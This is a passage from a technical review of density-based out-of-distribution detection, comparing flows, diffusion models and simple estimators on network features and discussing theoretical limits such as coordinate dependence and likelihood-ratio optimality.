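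The method needs no OOD data and uses the calibration images to set the false-alarm rate. It reached 94.6% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 98.6% with the datasets swapped. With CelebA as the training data, it scored 91.0% against CIFAR-10 and 98.6% against SVHN, compared with 72.8% and 17.9% for the plain likelihood. CIFAR-10 against CelebA remained difficult, at 67.1%. Over 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and snow, it averaged 85%, versus 78% for density of states and 59% for the likelihood.

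The method works poorly on images with flat backgrounds. The flow fails to turn large patches of constant colour into proper noise, so the patches remain visible in the noise vector. This also happens with CIFAR-10 images, so some simple in-distribution images get high OOD scores. A better flow might fix this, but the two statistics would still test only some of the ways a vector can differ from Gaussian noise.

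Kim and Yoon use the entropy gap instead. When they added noise only to SVHN images, the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 approached 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' experiment. In practice, nobody knows in advance which images are OOD, so Kim and Yoon add noise to every image in proportion to how unfamiliar it looks. They compare its features, from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, with those of all the ID images and take the highest cosine similarity λ. The noise has standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ), and the score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image.

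On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC of a residual flow from 2.6% to 99.2%, and the lowest AUROC over ten dataset pairs was 92.1%. But the similarity λ on its own scored 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and equalled or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs. Kim and Yoon don't claim to improve on λ. When they fed the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, it still scored 99.4%, so it was mostly measuring how much noise they had added.

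To see whether the flow ever adds anything, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the random numbers alone scored 75.9% and the full method scored 81.6%. The residual flow's likelihood alone scores 99.7% on that pair, so adding the random numbers removed most of the flow's ability to separate the datasets.

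## Deep density models of network features

Ding and colleagues attribute the failures on images to the pixels rather than to likelihood itself. Two photographs of the same object can be far apart in pixel space if one is shifted sideways, while photographs of different objects can be close if their colours and textures match. A good encoder groups images by content instead. It also gives the density model far fewer values to fit, since a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and a typical vision transformer turns it into 768 features. The engineer therefore keeps the encoder frozen, trains a diffusion model or a normalizing flow on the features of the ID images, and flags inputs whose features get a low likelihood.

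### How a diffusion model scores a feature vector

Training adds noise to each feature vector z through a random process that runs from t = 0 to t = 1:

dz = −½ β(t) z dt + √β(t) dw

Here w is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and β(t) sets how fast the process runs. The first term shrinks the vector and the second adds noise. Ding and colleagues raise β from 0.2 to 20, so by t = 1 the vector has shrunk to about 0.6% of its original length and is much smaller than the noise.

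A neural network then learns the score s(z, t), the gradient of the log-density of the noisy vectors at time t. Nobody can compute this gradient directly for real features, but a noisy vector equals αz + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α and σ are known for every t. A network that minimizes the squared error in predicting −ε/σ from the noisy vector learns the score.

The score gives a second way to move vectors from t = 0 to t = 1, this time without randomness:

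dz/dt = −½ β(t) [z + s(z, t)]

This is the probability-flow equation. At every time t, vectors that follow it have the same distribution as vectors that follow the random process, so ID features end up as Gaussian noise. Each vector now has a single path, so the change-of-variables rule for flows applies. The log-density of z is the Gaussian log-density at the end of its path, plus the integral along the path of the divergence of the equation's right-hand side.

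Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the network has learned the score exactly. The path stretches the distribution tenfold, so it maps 0.2 to 2. The standard Gaussian log-density at 2 is −2.92, and the integral of the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Their sum, −0.62, is the correct log-density of 0.2.

The slow part is computing the divergence, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of J, the matrix of derivatives of the right-hand side. For 768 features, an exact calculation takes 768 derivative computations at every step of the path. Hutchinson's estimator needs only one. It draws a vector e whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computes eᵀJe. This product multiplies each diagonal entry of J by 1 and every other entry by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the contributions of the other entries average to zero over many draws, leaving the divergence. Because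 e is random, the same image can get a slightly different score each time.

### Nine encoders on ImageNet

Ding and colleagues trained such a model on features of the ImageNet training images, along with a second version that also takes a class label as input. At test time, the second version receives the classifier's predicted label, so it computes an OOD image's density within the class the image most resembles. The OOD data were OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, which they treat as near-OOD.

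With features from ViT, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the class-conditional diffusion model had the best average AUROC, 96.35%. ViM, which combines the classifier's raw scores with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation, had 96.23%, and the Mahalanobis distance had 96.02%. Their FPR95 figures were 17.1%, 18.1% and 19.5%, respectively. These differences are small, and the diffusion model led on only two of the four OOD sets. The added complexity was easier to justify for the version without class labels, which reached an AUROC of 95.2%, against 92.5% for nearest neighbours, and accepted 22.8% of OOD images, against 39.2%.

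Results are less favourable for the other encoders. The table shows average AUROC in percent over the same four OOD sets. Swin and DeiT are transformers, and RepVGG, ResNet-50d and BiT are convolutional networks. The last three encoders in the table were trained without labels, so detectors that need a classifier can't be used with them.

| Encoder | Features | Diffusion | Diffusion, with classes | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbours |
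|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 768 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| Swin | 1,024 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| DeiT | 768 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| RepVGG | 2,560 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50d | 2,048 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| BiT | 2,048 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 90.9 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 768 | 63.8 | – | – | – | 66.6 |
| DINO | 768 | 87.2 | – | – | – | 87.3 |
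| DINOv2 | 768 | 93.2 | – | – | – | 93.1 |

On all five supervised encoders other than ViT, both diffusion models scored below the Mahalanobis distance, ViM and nearest neighbours. Ding and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are harder because they have more features, which may require a larger diffusion model, and because their activations can't be negative. That can't be the whole explanation, because the diffusion models scored about 12 points lower on DeiT than on ViT, which has the same architecture and number of features.

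The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detector, most clearly among the three encoders trained without labels. The diffusion model's AUROC varied by 29 points across these three encoders, while the label-free detectors were within 3 points of each other on each encoder. With BiT, however, the detectors differed by about 9 points.

The reversal seen on pixels can also occur in feature space, as it did with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the diffusion model's AUROC on MAE features was 41.4%, worse than guessing. Nearest neighbours got 48.0%, so the features were probably at fault.

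A test on tissue samples gave the same pattern. The ID data were image patches without tumours, and the OOD data were patches with them. With Uni, an encoder trained on pathology images, the diffusion model scored 89.4% and nearest neighbours 88.4%. With DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs, both scored close to 61%.

The model needs little compute for a deep generative model. Training took about 12 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, and the trained model scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. It has no neighbour count or number of principal directions to set, although users still have to choose the network and its training schedule.

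### Järve's comparison with simple estimators

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) asked the same question with a smaller encoder in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD, a public benchmark for OOD detectors, standardised each of the 512 features to mean 0 and variance 1, and trained a diffusion model on these features. They compared several scores, including the exact likelihood, which is the full sum described above, and the prior likelihood, which keeps only the sum's first term, the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path. They also fitted a KDE, a Gaussian mixture and a single Gaussian to the same features.

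The table gives AUROC in percent for three ID datasets, each with near-OOD and far-OOD data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The first two rows are established detectors that use the same encoder.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
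| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| Diffusion, exact likelihood | 87.3 | 91.7 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 52.2 | 63.8 |
| Diffusion, prior likelihood | 89.4 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Single Gaussian, diagonal | 69.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Gaussian mixture, diagonal | 62.9 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 75.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| KDE | 59.6 | 60.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 50.7 | 50.8 |

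On CIFAR-10 the diffusion model came close to the best detectors. On ImageNet-200 its exact likelihood was barely better than guessing on near-OOD data, 29 points behind nearest neighbours and 19 behind the diagonal Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or undertrained for 200 classes. The number of classes can't be the only obstacle, because Ding and colleagues' model worked with 1,000 classes on ViT features.

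The table doesn't support very well the conclusion Järve and colleagues draw from it, that better density estimators give better detection except on ImageNet-200. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which compares two fitted Gaussians, beat the exact likelihood in all six columns. The mixture did worse than the single Gaussian in five of the six, although it includes the single Gaussian as a special case and so should fit the ID data at least as well.

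Diagonal covariances and small numbers of components also limited the Gaussians in the lower rows. The single Gaussian put all classes into one cloud. The mixtures had 20 components for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 50 for the 200 classes of ImageNet-200, so many of the components had to cover several classes. Mukhoti and colleagues' full-covariance class Gaussians did far better on similar near-OOD data, though on a different network.

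A KDE on hundreds of features ranks inputs in much the same order as their distance to the nearest training point. Yet on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, the KDE scored 31 points below nearest neighbours with the same encoder. Because the two methods are nearly equivalent, such a large gap probably comes from the settings.

Järve and colleagues tuned the KDE's bandwidth on ID data, choosing 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for the other two datasets. These kernels are narrow. If a query's two nearest training points are at squared distances of 400 and 404, the nearer one contributes about 3,000 times as much to the density as the other at a bandwidth of 0.5, and e²⁰⁰ times as much at 0.1. The KDE's score therefore probably depended almost entirely on the distance to the single nearest neighbour, whereas Sun and colleagues use the distance to the 50th on CIFAR-10.

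The second difference is the length of the feature vectors. The nearest-neighbour detector rescales every vector to length 1, which lowered its FPR95 by 61 points in an ImageNet test by Sun and colleagues. Standardising each feature, as Järve and colleagues did for the diffusion model, leaves the lengths unequal. A KDE on rescaled features, with a bandwidth wide enough to include a few dozen neighbours, would be a fairer test, and I expect its results would be close to those in the nearest-neighbour row.

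The diffusion model handled the unequal lengths, at least on CIFAR-10, which gives it an advantage over a badly scaled KDE. But training it on an older graphics card took about 200 minutes for each CIFAR dataset and 1,130 minutes (19 hours) for ImageNet-200. The simple estimators took under a minute on a laptop processor, except the mixture, which took about a minute on CIFAR and 7.5 minutes on ImageNet-200.

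Järve and colleagues also proposed a score that still performed well on ImageNet-200, reaching 80.9% on near-OOD data and 85.7% on far-OOD data. It takes the classifier's five most likely classes and measures how well the diffusion model removes noise from the features when given each class in turn. The score is the highest value after passing the five errors through a softmax. It measures how clearly one class fits better than the others, so it resembles a classifier's confidence more than a density.

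### Normalizing flows and the length of the vectors

Normalizing flows give stronger evidence that the length of the feature vectors matters. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) trained a small normalizing flow (Glow) on the features of frozen classifiers, with and without rescaling the vectors to length 1. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, rescaling raised the AUROC from 57.7% to 85.9% against CIFAR-100 and from 85.6% to 96.5% against SVHN. The 57.7% is close to the KDE's 59.6% in the previous table, which came from the same kind of network on similar near-OOD data.

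The next table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour figures are from Sun and colleagues, who used a separately trained network.

| OOD data | Flow, original length | Flow, length 1 | Nearest neighbours, length 1 | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87.0 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 90.4 |
| iNaturalist | 49.8 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 96.4 |
| SUN | 60.2 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 94.4 |
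| Places | 58.9 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 91.9 |

After rescaling, the flow was within about four points of nearest neighbours on every dataset. Both were excellent on textures but far behind ReAct, the activation-clipping method, on the other three. The flow, a neural network with millions of parameters, seems to have captured much the same information about these features as a plain distance search.

Rescaling mattered less for Swin-T, a small transformer, where it helped on Textures and iNaturalist and slightly hurt on SUN and Places. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues trains on feature vectors without rescaling them, so unequal lengths may account for some of the diffusion model's weakness with the convolutional encoders in the ImageNet comparison above.

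Cook and colleagues trained each flow for a single pass through the data, because longer training made detection worse. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC fell from 96.1% after the first pass to 84.4% after a thousand, as the likelihood of the OOD features rose along with that of the ID features. The best stopping point came well before the likelihood of held-out ID data stopped improving, and it varied with the OOD dataset, the flow and the encoder. An engineer with only ID data therefore can't find it, so training for one pass is a convention. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models that fit DINOv2 features better also detected OOD data better.

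Rescaling may be part of the reason. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume, so a flow that models all 512 dimensions can keep raising the likelihood by concentrating its density ever closer to that surface. This doesn't help it distinguish one point on the sphere from another.

Flows that estimate density better weren't reliably better at detection either. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, RealNVP, an older and simpler design, scored 86.3%, Glow scored 85.9%, and Residual Flow, the best density estimator of the three, scored 80.3%. Against SVHN, RealNVP scored lowest at 92.1%, while the other two scored about 97%.

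The encoder again made a large difference. Cook and colleagues repeated the procedure on 80 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with Textures as the OOD data. The AUROC was higher for encoders that pack each class into a tight cluster (a correlation of 0.72) and lower for those that spread their features over more of the sphere (−0.68). Cluster tightness had almost no correlation with classification accuracy, so the most accurate classifier isn't necessarily a good basis for a detector.

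### Larger encoders need less from the density model

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil tested whether a complicated density model still helps when the encoder is good. They compared a single full-covariance Gaussian, fitted without labels, with ReSCOPED, a detector built on a small diffusion model of about 8 million parameters.

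ReSCOPED doesn't compute a likelihood. Its diffusion model learns the score at many noise levels, but the detector uses only one of them. Barkley and colleagues chose that level by trying several on a single pair of datasets, SVHN and CelebA, and kept it for all their comparisons. At that level, the detector calculates

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where s is the learned score and κ is minus the sum of the diagonal entries of its derivative matrix. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) is −z and κ is d, so T is ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical points. A one-dimensional KDE then learns which values of T are normal for ID data, so the detector can flag values that are too high or too low. This avoids following a path and takes a single derivative computation. Training took two minutes on one graphics card.

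The table gives AUROC in percent for three sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. The near-OOD data for ImageNet-200 are the ones Järve and colleagues used.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Gaussian | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200 near-OOD, Gaussian | ImageNet-200 near-OOD, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 86.4 | 86.4 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| DINOv3 base | 92.3 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 83.4 |
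| DINOv3 large | 97.0 | 96.9 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

On ImageNet-200, switching from the small encoder to the large one improved the Gaussian by 18 points and narrowed the gap between the two detectors from 9.3 points to 0.5. The Gaussian has enough data here because all the training images contribute to one covariance matrix.

Barkley and colleagues found the same convergence in Qwen3 language models. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence and tested whether the detectors could tell film reviews from other kinds of text. With the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the Gaussian scored 93.9% and ReSCOPED 76.4%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the Gaussian scored 95.1% and ReSCOPED 94.9%. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds per query, so it could screen a prompt before the model starts answering.

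These encoders were trained on far more data than the ID datasets contain, so a detector that flags CIFAR-100 as OOD may be relying on an encoder trained on many photographs of the same kinds of object. The results show that a simple density works when the encoder already separates ID from OOD inputs. They are weaker evidence that it works for inputs that are also new to the encoder.

Differences between density models were also small for networks that match images with text. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) compared two density models on frozen embeddings from CLIP and SigLIP, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.04.

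### What each encoder leaves out

A density model can't detect a change that the encoder removes. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models…*, trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 features from three encoders and used the full probability-flow likelihood. The last column of the table covers CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions. The entries are AUROC in percent, and the nearest-neighbour rows use the same encoders.

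| Encoder and detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, diffusion | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbours | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| DINOv2, diffusion | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 97.0 | 77.5 | 93.6 |
| All three, diffusion | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |

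DINOv2's features change little when an image is blurred, so likelihoods computed from them barely respond to corruption. ResNet-50's features do respond to corruption but separate CIFAR-100 poorly. These weaknesses explain only part of the diffusion likelihood's poor results, because nearest neighbours beat it in seven of the nine comparisons and, on DINOv2's features, detected much of the corruption it missed.

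The last row combines the encoders. Bhuyan converts each log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a lower one, and flags an image if the smallest p-value across the encoders is below a threshold. This needs no OOD data. Bhuyan proves that, at any given threshold, the combination catches at least as many OOD inputs as its best member. But it also raises more false alarms at that threshold. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% with three independent encoders, each one has to use a threshold of about 1.7%. That is probably why the combination scores below the best single diffusion model in every column.

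The combination was the only detector in the comparison to reach 94% on all three of these datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it fell to 80.6% on SVHN, where nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features reached 88.1%.

On a small dataset, density models can also take up more memory than the data a nearest-neighbour search would need to store. Bhuyan trained two diffusion models per encoder, one on standardised features and one on the originals, with 285 million parameters in total. The three encoders together produce 3,328 features per image, so storing them for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 166 million numbers.

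## Why low density need not mean out-of-distribution

Estimation error or a badly chosen model family could explain most of the failures described so far. But flagging low-density inputs can fail even with the exact density of the ID data, because that density contains no information about where OOD inputs fall.

### A narrow Gaussian inside a wide one

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a one-dimensional example. The ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model matches it exactly. The OOD data follow a Gaussian with the same mean but a small standard deviation ε. Under the model, the average log-densities are

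ID data: −½ log 2π − ½

OOD data: −½ log 2π − ε²/2

For ε = 0.1, these are −1.419 and −0.924, so the OOD inputs look more normal than the ID inputs. A detector that accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96 accepts practically all the OOD inputs, and its AUROC is 6.3%.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) argue in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that the entropy identity from the section on image models explains reversals like this one. The narrow Gaussian's divergence from the model lowers its average log-density by 1.808, but its entropy is 2.303 lower than that of the ID data, which raises the average by more.

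The reversal gets worse with more features. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that an OOD input gets a higher log-density than an ID input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the difference between the two log-densities. With 512 independent features and ε = 0.1, this probability is at least 99.6%. With ε = 0.9, the OOD features vary only 10% less than the ID features, but the AUROC of the exact density is still about 1%.

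Similarly, real encoders often produce shorter feature vectors for OOD images than for ID images. Zhang and Wischik also cite Nalisnick and colleagues' variance explanation for SVHN, but the faint-noise experiment is evidence against it.

Zhang and Wischik conclude that researchers have confused outlier detection with OOD detection. An outlier is a value that the ID distribution rarely produces, and low density is a reasonable test for that. The goal of OOD detection is to determine whether an input came from another distribution, which may well produce values that are ordinary for ID data.

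Whether accepting such inputs does harm depends on the dimension. In one dimension, many training examples lie near zero, so the classifier may handle OOD inputs there well. In 512 dimensions, almost no training examples lie in the dense centre, so the classifier has not learned to handle inputs in the region that the detector scores as most in-distribution.

### The same inputs in different coordinates

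Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when a feature is stretched or compressed. Suppose a feature x is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1, and an engineer stores y = x² instead. Squaring squeezes small values together and spreads large ones apart, and the change-of-variables formula accounts for this by dividing the density by the derivative, 2x. At x = 0.1 the density becomes 1/0.2 = 5, and at x = 0.9 it becomes 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

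| Stored feature | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Inputs flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | no basis for choosing |
| x² | 5 | 0.56 | x above 0.95 |
| √x | 0.63 | 1.90 | x below 0.05 |

The inputs are identical in all three rows, and each density is exact. Only the choice of coordinates decides which inputs count as unusual.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound detector should not behave like this. An invertible change of coordinates preserves all the information about an object, so with unlimited data it should not affect whether the object is an anomaly. They also prove that for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, an invertible map exists that makes the density of every point equal to its score. The map only has to replace one coordinate with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. If the original density p is 1 and the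 desired density is 1/(2x), the integral is x², which is the map in the second row of the table.

Some methods train an encoder so that its features follow a standard Gaussian, but this doesn't solve the problem either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, with at least two features, an invertible map can leave this distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of any two points. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then twists a small disc to swap the two points, and finally undoes the first step.

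Engineers don't normally build features to mislead a detector, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. But the default coordinates are also a choice, because cameras and image software transform the data before anyone fits a model. Thresholding even a perfect density of raw pixel values can flag different outliers than a person would. Le Lan and Dinh built an image in which about one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are near-black. A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold flags only the grey ones. The near-black colours occupy 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so white and near-black pixels have the same density.

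Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) give an example from particle physics in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*. Physicists looking for collisions that known processes don't explain can use the masses of the two main jets, which are sprays of particles. They often take the logarithm of these masses because the range is so wide. This multiplies the density by the product of the two masses, which raises the density of collisions with heavy jets relative to the others. Kasieczka and colleagues fitted a normalizing flow to simulated ordinary collisions, once with the masses and once with their logarithms, and each time selected the 1% of collisions with the lowest density. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of the collisions, though errors in the fitted flows may account for some of the disagreement.

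They also used an example in which the densities are known. The ID and OOD data follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 1, respectively. In one dimension, the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 64%. Replacing each value with its rank in the ID distribution, from 0 to 1, makes the ID data uniform, so the AUROC is 50%. Transforming the original values with tanh(x + 2) instead gives an AUROC of about 25%, because the new density is highest near x = 2. Flows and autoencoders trained on a two-dimensional version followed the same pattern. A classifier trained to separate ID data from a mixture containing 10% OOD data did equally well on the original data and both transformed versions.

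### What this means for network features

Standardising each feature divides the density by the same constant everywhere, so exact densities rank points in the same order as before. A full-covariance Gaussian refitted to the standardised features also gives the same ranking. A KDE with the same bandwidth for every feature does not, because changing the scale of one feature changes which training points are close.

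Taking logarithms or applying a network's activation function generally changes how density ranks images, because it stretches some regions more than others. This would be true even if a layer lost no information. Real layers also merge some inputs, so the difference can be larger. Two detectors that use different layers therefore have different definitions of "unusual", and better density estimation won't make them agree. Rescaling every vector to length 1 is a more drastic change, because it discards the length.

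A normalizing flow gives each image a density in two coordinate systems, the noise vector and the image pixels. Glow could therefore give house numbers slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images in noise coordinates and far higher density in pixel coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that choosing better features doesn't solve the problem, because even a short list of features that describe only what matters in an image can be stretched to produce any ranking of images by density. They conclude that identifying suitable features for a density-based detector requires some prior knowledge of the anomalies.

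Zhang and colleagues object that the argument doesn't apply to OOD inputs whose true density is zero, because the density stays zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive, and that nobody knows whether real anomalies are impossible under the ID distribution. The objection is correct for exact densities, but the deep density models that engineers use assign positive density everywhere, so a change of coordinates can reorder their scores.

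### No score detects everything

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on every detector that judges one input at a time, whether or not it uses densities. Such a detector reduces each input to a single score, and many different inputs normally share the same score. For any score of this kind, there are OOD distributions on which the detector does no better than guessing, even if it uses the exact ID density.

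The proof constructs such a distribution by moving probability between ID inputs that share a score. It does this for many scores, keeping the total probability of each score the same. The resulting OOD distribution has exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID distribution, so any threshold flags the same share of ID and OOD inputs and the AUROC is 50%.

In one example, two features follow a standard Gaussian, so the density depends only on the distance from the centre. One OOD distribution flips the sign of the second feature whenever the two signs differ, which leaves two quadrants empty. Another moves every point to the diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Both are easy to see in a plot, but neither the density detector nor the typicality test can tell them from the ID data, because both methods use only the density. A rule that flags points with two equal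 features would catch every point on the diagonal and raise practically no false alarms, though it would miss almost all other OOD points.

The encoder is part of the score, so the same argument applies to any change that an encoder removes, such as blur, which barely changes DINOv2's features.

The theorem rules out a detector that is best for all OOD data, so comparing two detectors requires some agreement about which OOD data matter. Many of the undetectable distributions are contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers will encounter any of them.

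Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study which assumptions let an algorithm that sees only ID samples bring its error as close to zero as desired by collecting more of them. Assuming that the ID and OOD regions never overlap isn't enough, because a finite sample can't rule out small holes between the training points, and OOD inputs might come from those holes. Detection becomes possible if the regions are at least some fixed distance apart, or if they don't overlap and either the ID or the OOD density is sufficiently smooth. In general, no sample size fixed in advance is large enough for every case. These conditions are weaker than knowing the OOD distribution, but they are still assumptions about it.

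### When thresholding the density is optimal

Now suppose the engineer knows both exact densities, p for ID data and q for OOD data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics from 1933, the best score is the ratio

r(x) = q(x)/p(x)

An engineer who tolerates 5% false alarms has a budget to spend on flagging regions of the input space. Flagging a small region costs its ID probability and catches its OOD probability, so the best strategy is to flag the regions with the highest ratio first. This works for any budget, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. It leads to the same ranking as the probability that an input is OOD, which is

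P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α r(x)))

where α is the share of OOD inputs.

For the narrow Gaussian with ε = 0.1, the ratio is highest at zero and falls in both directions. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector flags values between −0.063 and 0.063 and catches 47% of the OOD inputs. Its AUROC is 93.7%. The density detector ranks inputs in exactly the opposite order, so its AUROC is 6.3%, the lowest any detector could have on this problem.

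If q is the same everywhere, the ratio is a constant divided by p, and flagging low ID density is the best strategy. Zhang and Wischik trace this idea to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Järve and colleagues proved that density also gives the highest possible AUROC in this case. Their argument applies more generally when the ratio depends on the input only through its ID density and rises as that density falls. This is true, for example, when the ID distribution is Gaussian and the OOD distribution is a wider Gaussian with the same centre.

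Earlier papers had made this assumption explicit. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, 2005) define density relative to a reference distribution and point out that Gaussian mixtures, KDEs and nearest-neighbour estimates implicitly assume a uniform reference. They show that finding low-density regions is equivalent to training a classifier to separate the data from artificial samples drawn from the reference. Scott and Blanchard (*Novelty detection*, 2009) warn that the uniform assumption can give arbitrarily poor results if the novel data are far from uniform and overlap the normal data.

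The uniform assumption also explains the coordinate problem. OOD data that are uniform in x² have density 2x in the original coordinate, so they are more common at large x, which is where the x² detector in the earlier table flags inputs. OOD data that are uniform in √x have density 1/(2√x), so they are more common at small x. Each detector is optimal for different OOD data. An engineer who chooses features for a density-based detector therefore also makes an assumption about the OOD data, usually without stating it.

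Uniform OOD data are also very easy to detect. Suppose 512 features follow a standard Gaussian on ID data, and OOD inputs are spread uniformly over a cube from −5 to 5 in every feature. A density detector would accept fewer than one in 10¹⁸⁶ of these OOD inputs. Almost any sensible detector would catch them, so the optimality result is little help with near-OOD inputs, which cluster close to the ID data.

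Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation can always make the OOD data uniform. This seems right for any single OOD distribution with a positive density, since Le Lan and Dinh use the same kind of transformation to make ID data uniform. But constructing the transformation requires knowing the OOD distribution, and it would leave most other OOD distributions non-uniform.

### Is a likelihood ratio a patch?

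Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is the optimal method, and that thresholding the density is the special case where q, the out-of-distribution density, is constant. On this view, the likelihood ratios that researchers often present as repairs for a failed density detector differ mainly in what they use in place of q. Ren and colleagues use a model of altered training data. The complexity correction amounts to using a distribution that gives an image probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the image's compressed length.

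Ratios have two advantages over densities. A change of coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor, which cancels, so the ranking doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the features. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the incoming data also cancels on average, leaving only the data's divergences from the ID model and from the reference model.

But the lemma guarantees the best detector only if q is the true OOD density. In the narrow Gaussian example, if an engineer guesses that OOD data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, the ratio rises away from zero and the AUROC is 6.3%, the same as for the density. If the engineer guesses 0.5 instead, the ratio falls away from zero and the AUROC is the optimal 93.7%, even though the guess is five times too wide. The guess doesn't have to be accurate in this example, but it has to be narrower than the in-distribution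 Gaussian.

Nearly any score can be written as a likelihood ratio, so being one is no evidence that a detector is good. For example, Zhang and Wischik interpret the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities as a likelihood ratio by setting q proportional to p multiplied by the exponential of that entropy. They say they know of no work on what this implied q looks like, and they leave open which references work across many kinds of OOD data. They suspect that real images from other sources work better than altered training images because the real images have more in common with the OOD test sets.

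Their argument therefore shows that plain density isn't a neutral default, since it uses a reference too, but the argument doesn't make any particular ratio trustworthy.

Scott and Blanchard avoid guessing q by using unlabelled data from deployment. If a share π of those data is OOD, their density divided by the ID density is

(1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x)

The mixture ratio increases with the ideal ratio, so both rank inputs identically, and the engineer doesn't need to know π. A classifier trained to separate clean ID data from the unlabelled mixture can learn this ranking without labelled OOD examples. Kasieczka and colleagues' coordinate-independent classifier works this way. But the method needs data from deployment, and it works poorly when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the mixture ratio is 0.99 where there are no OOD data, and only 1.09 where OOD data are ten times as dense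 as ID data.

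## Which assumptions can be checked before deployment

An engineer who has only ID data must make several untested assumptions before using a density-based detector. The table lists the main ones for a detector that works on a network's features.

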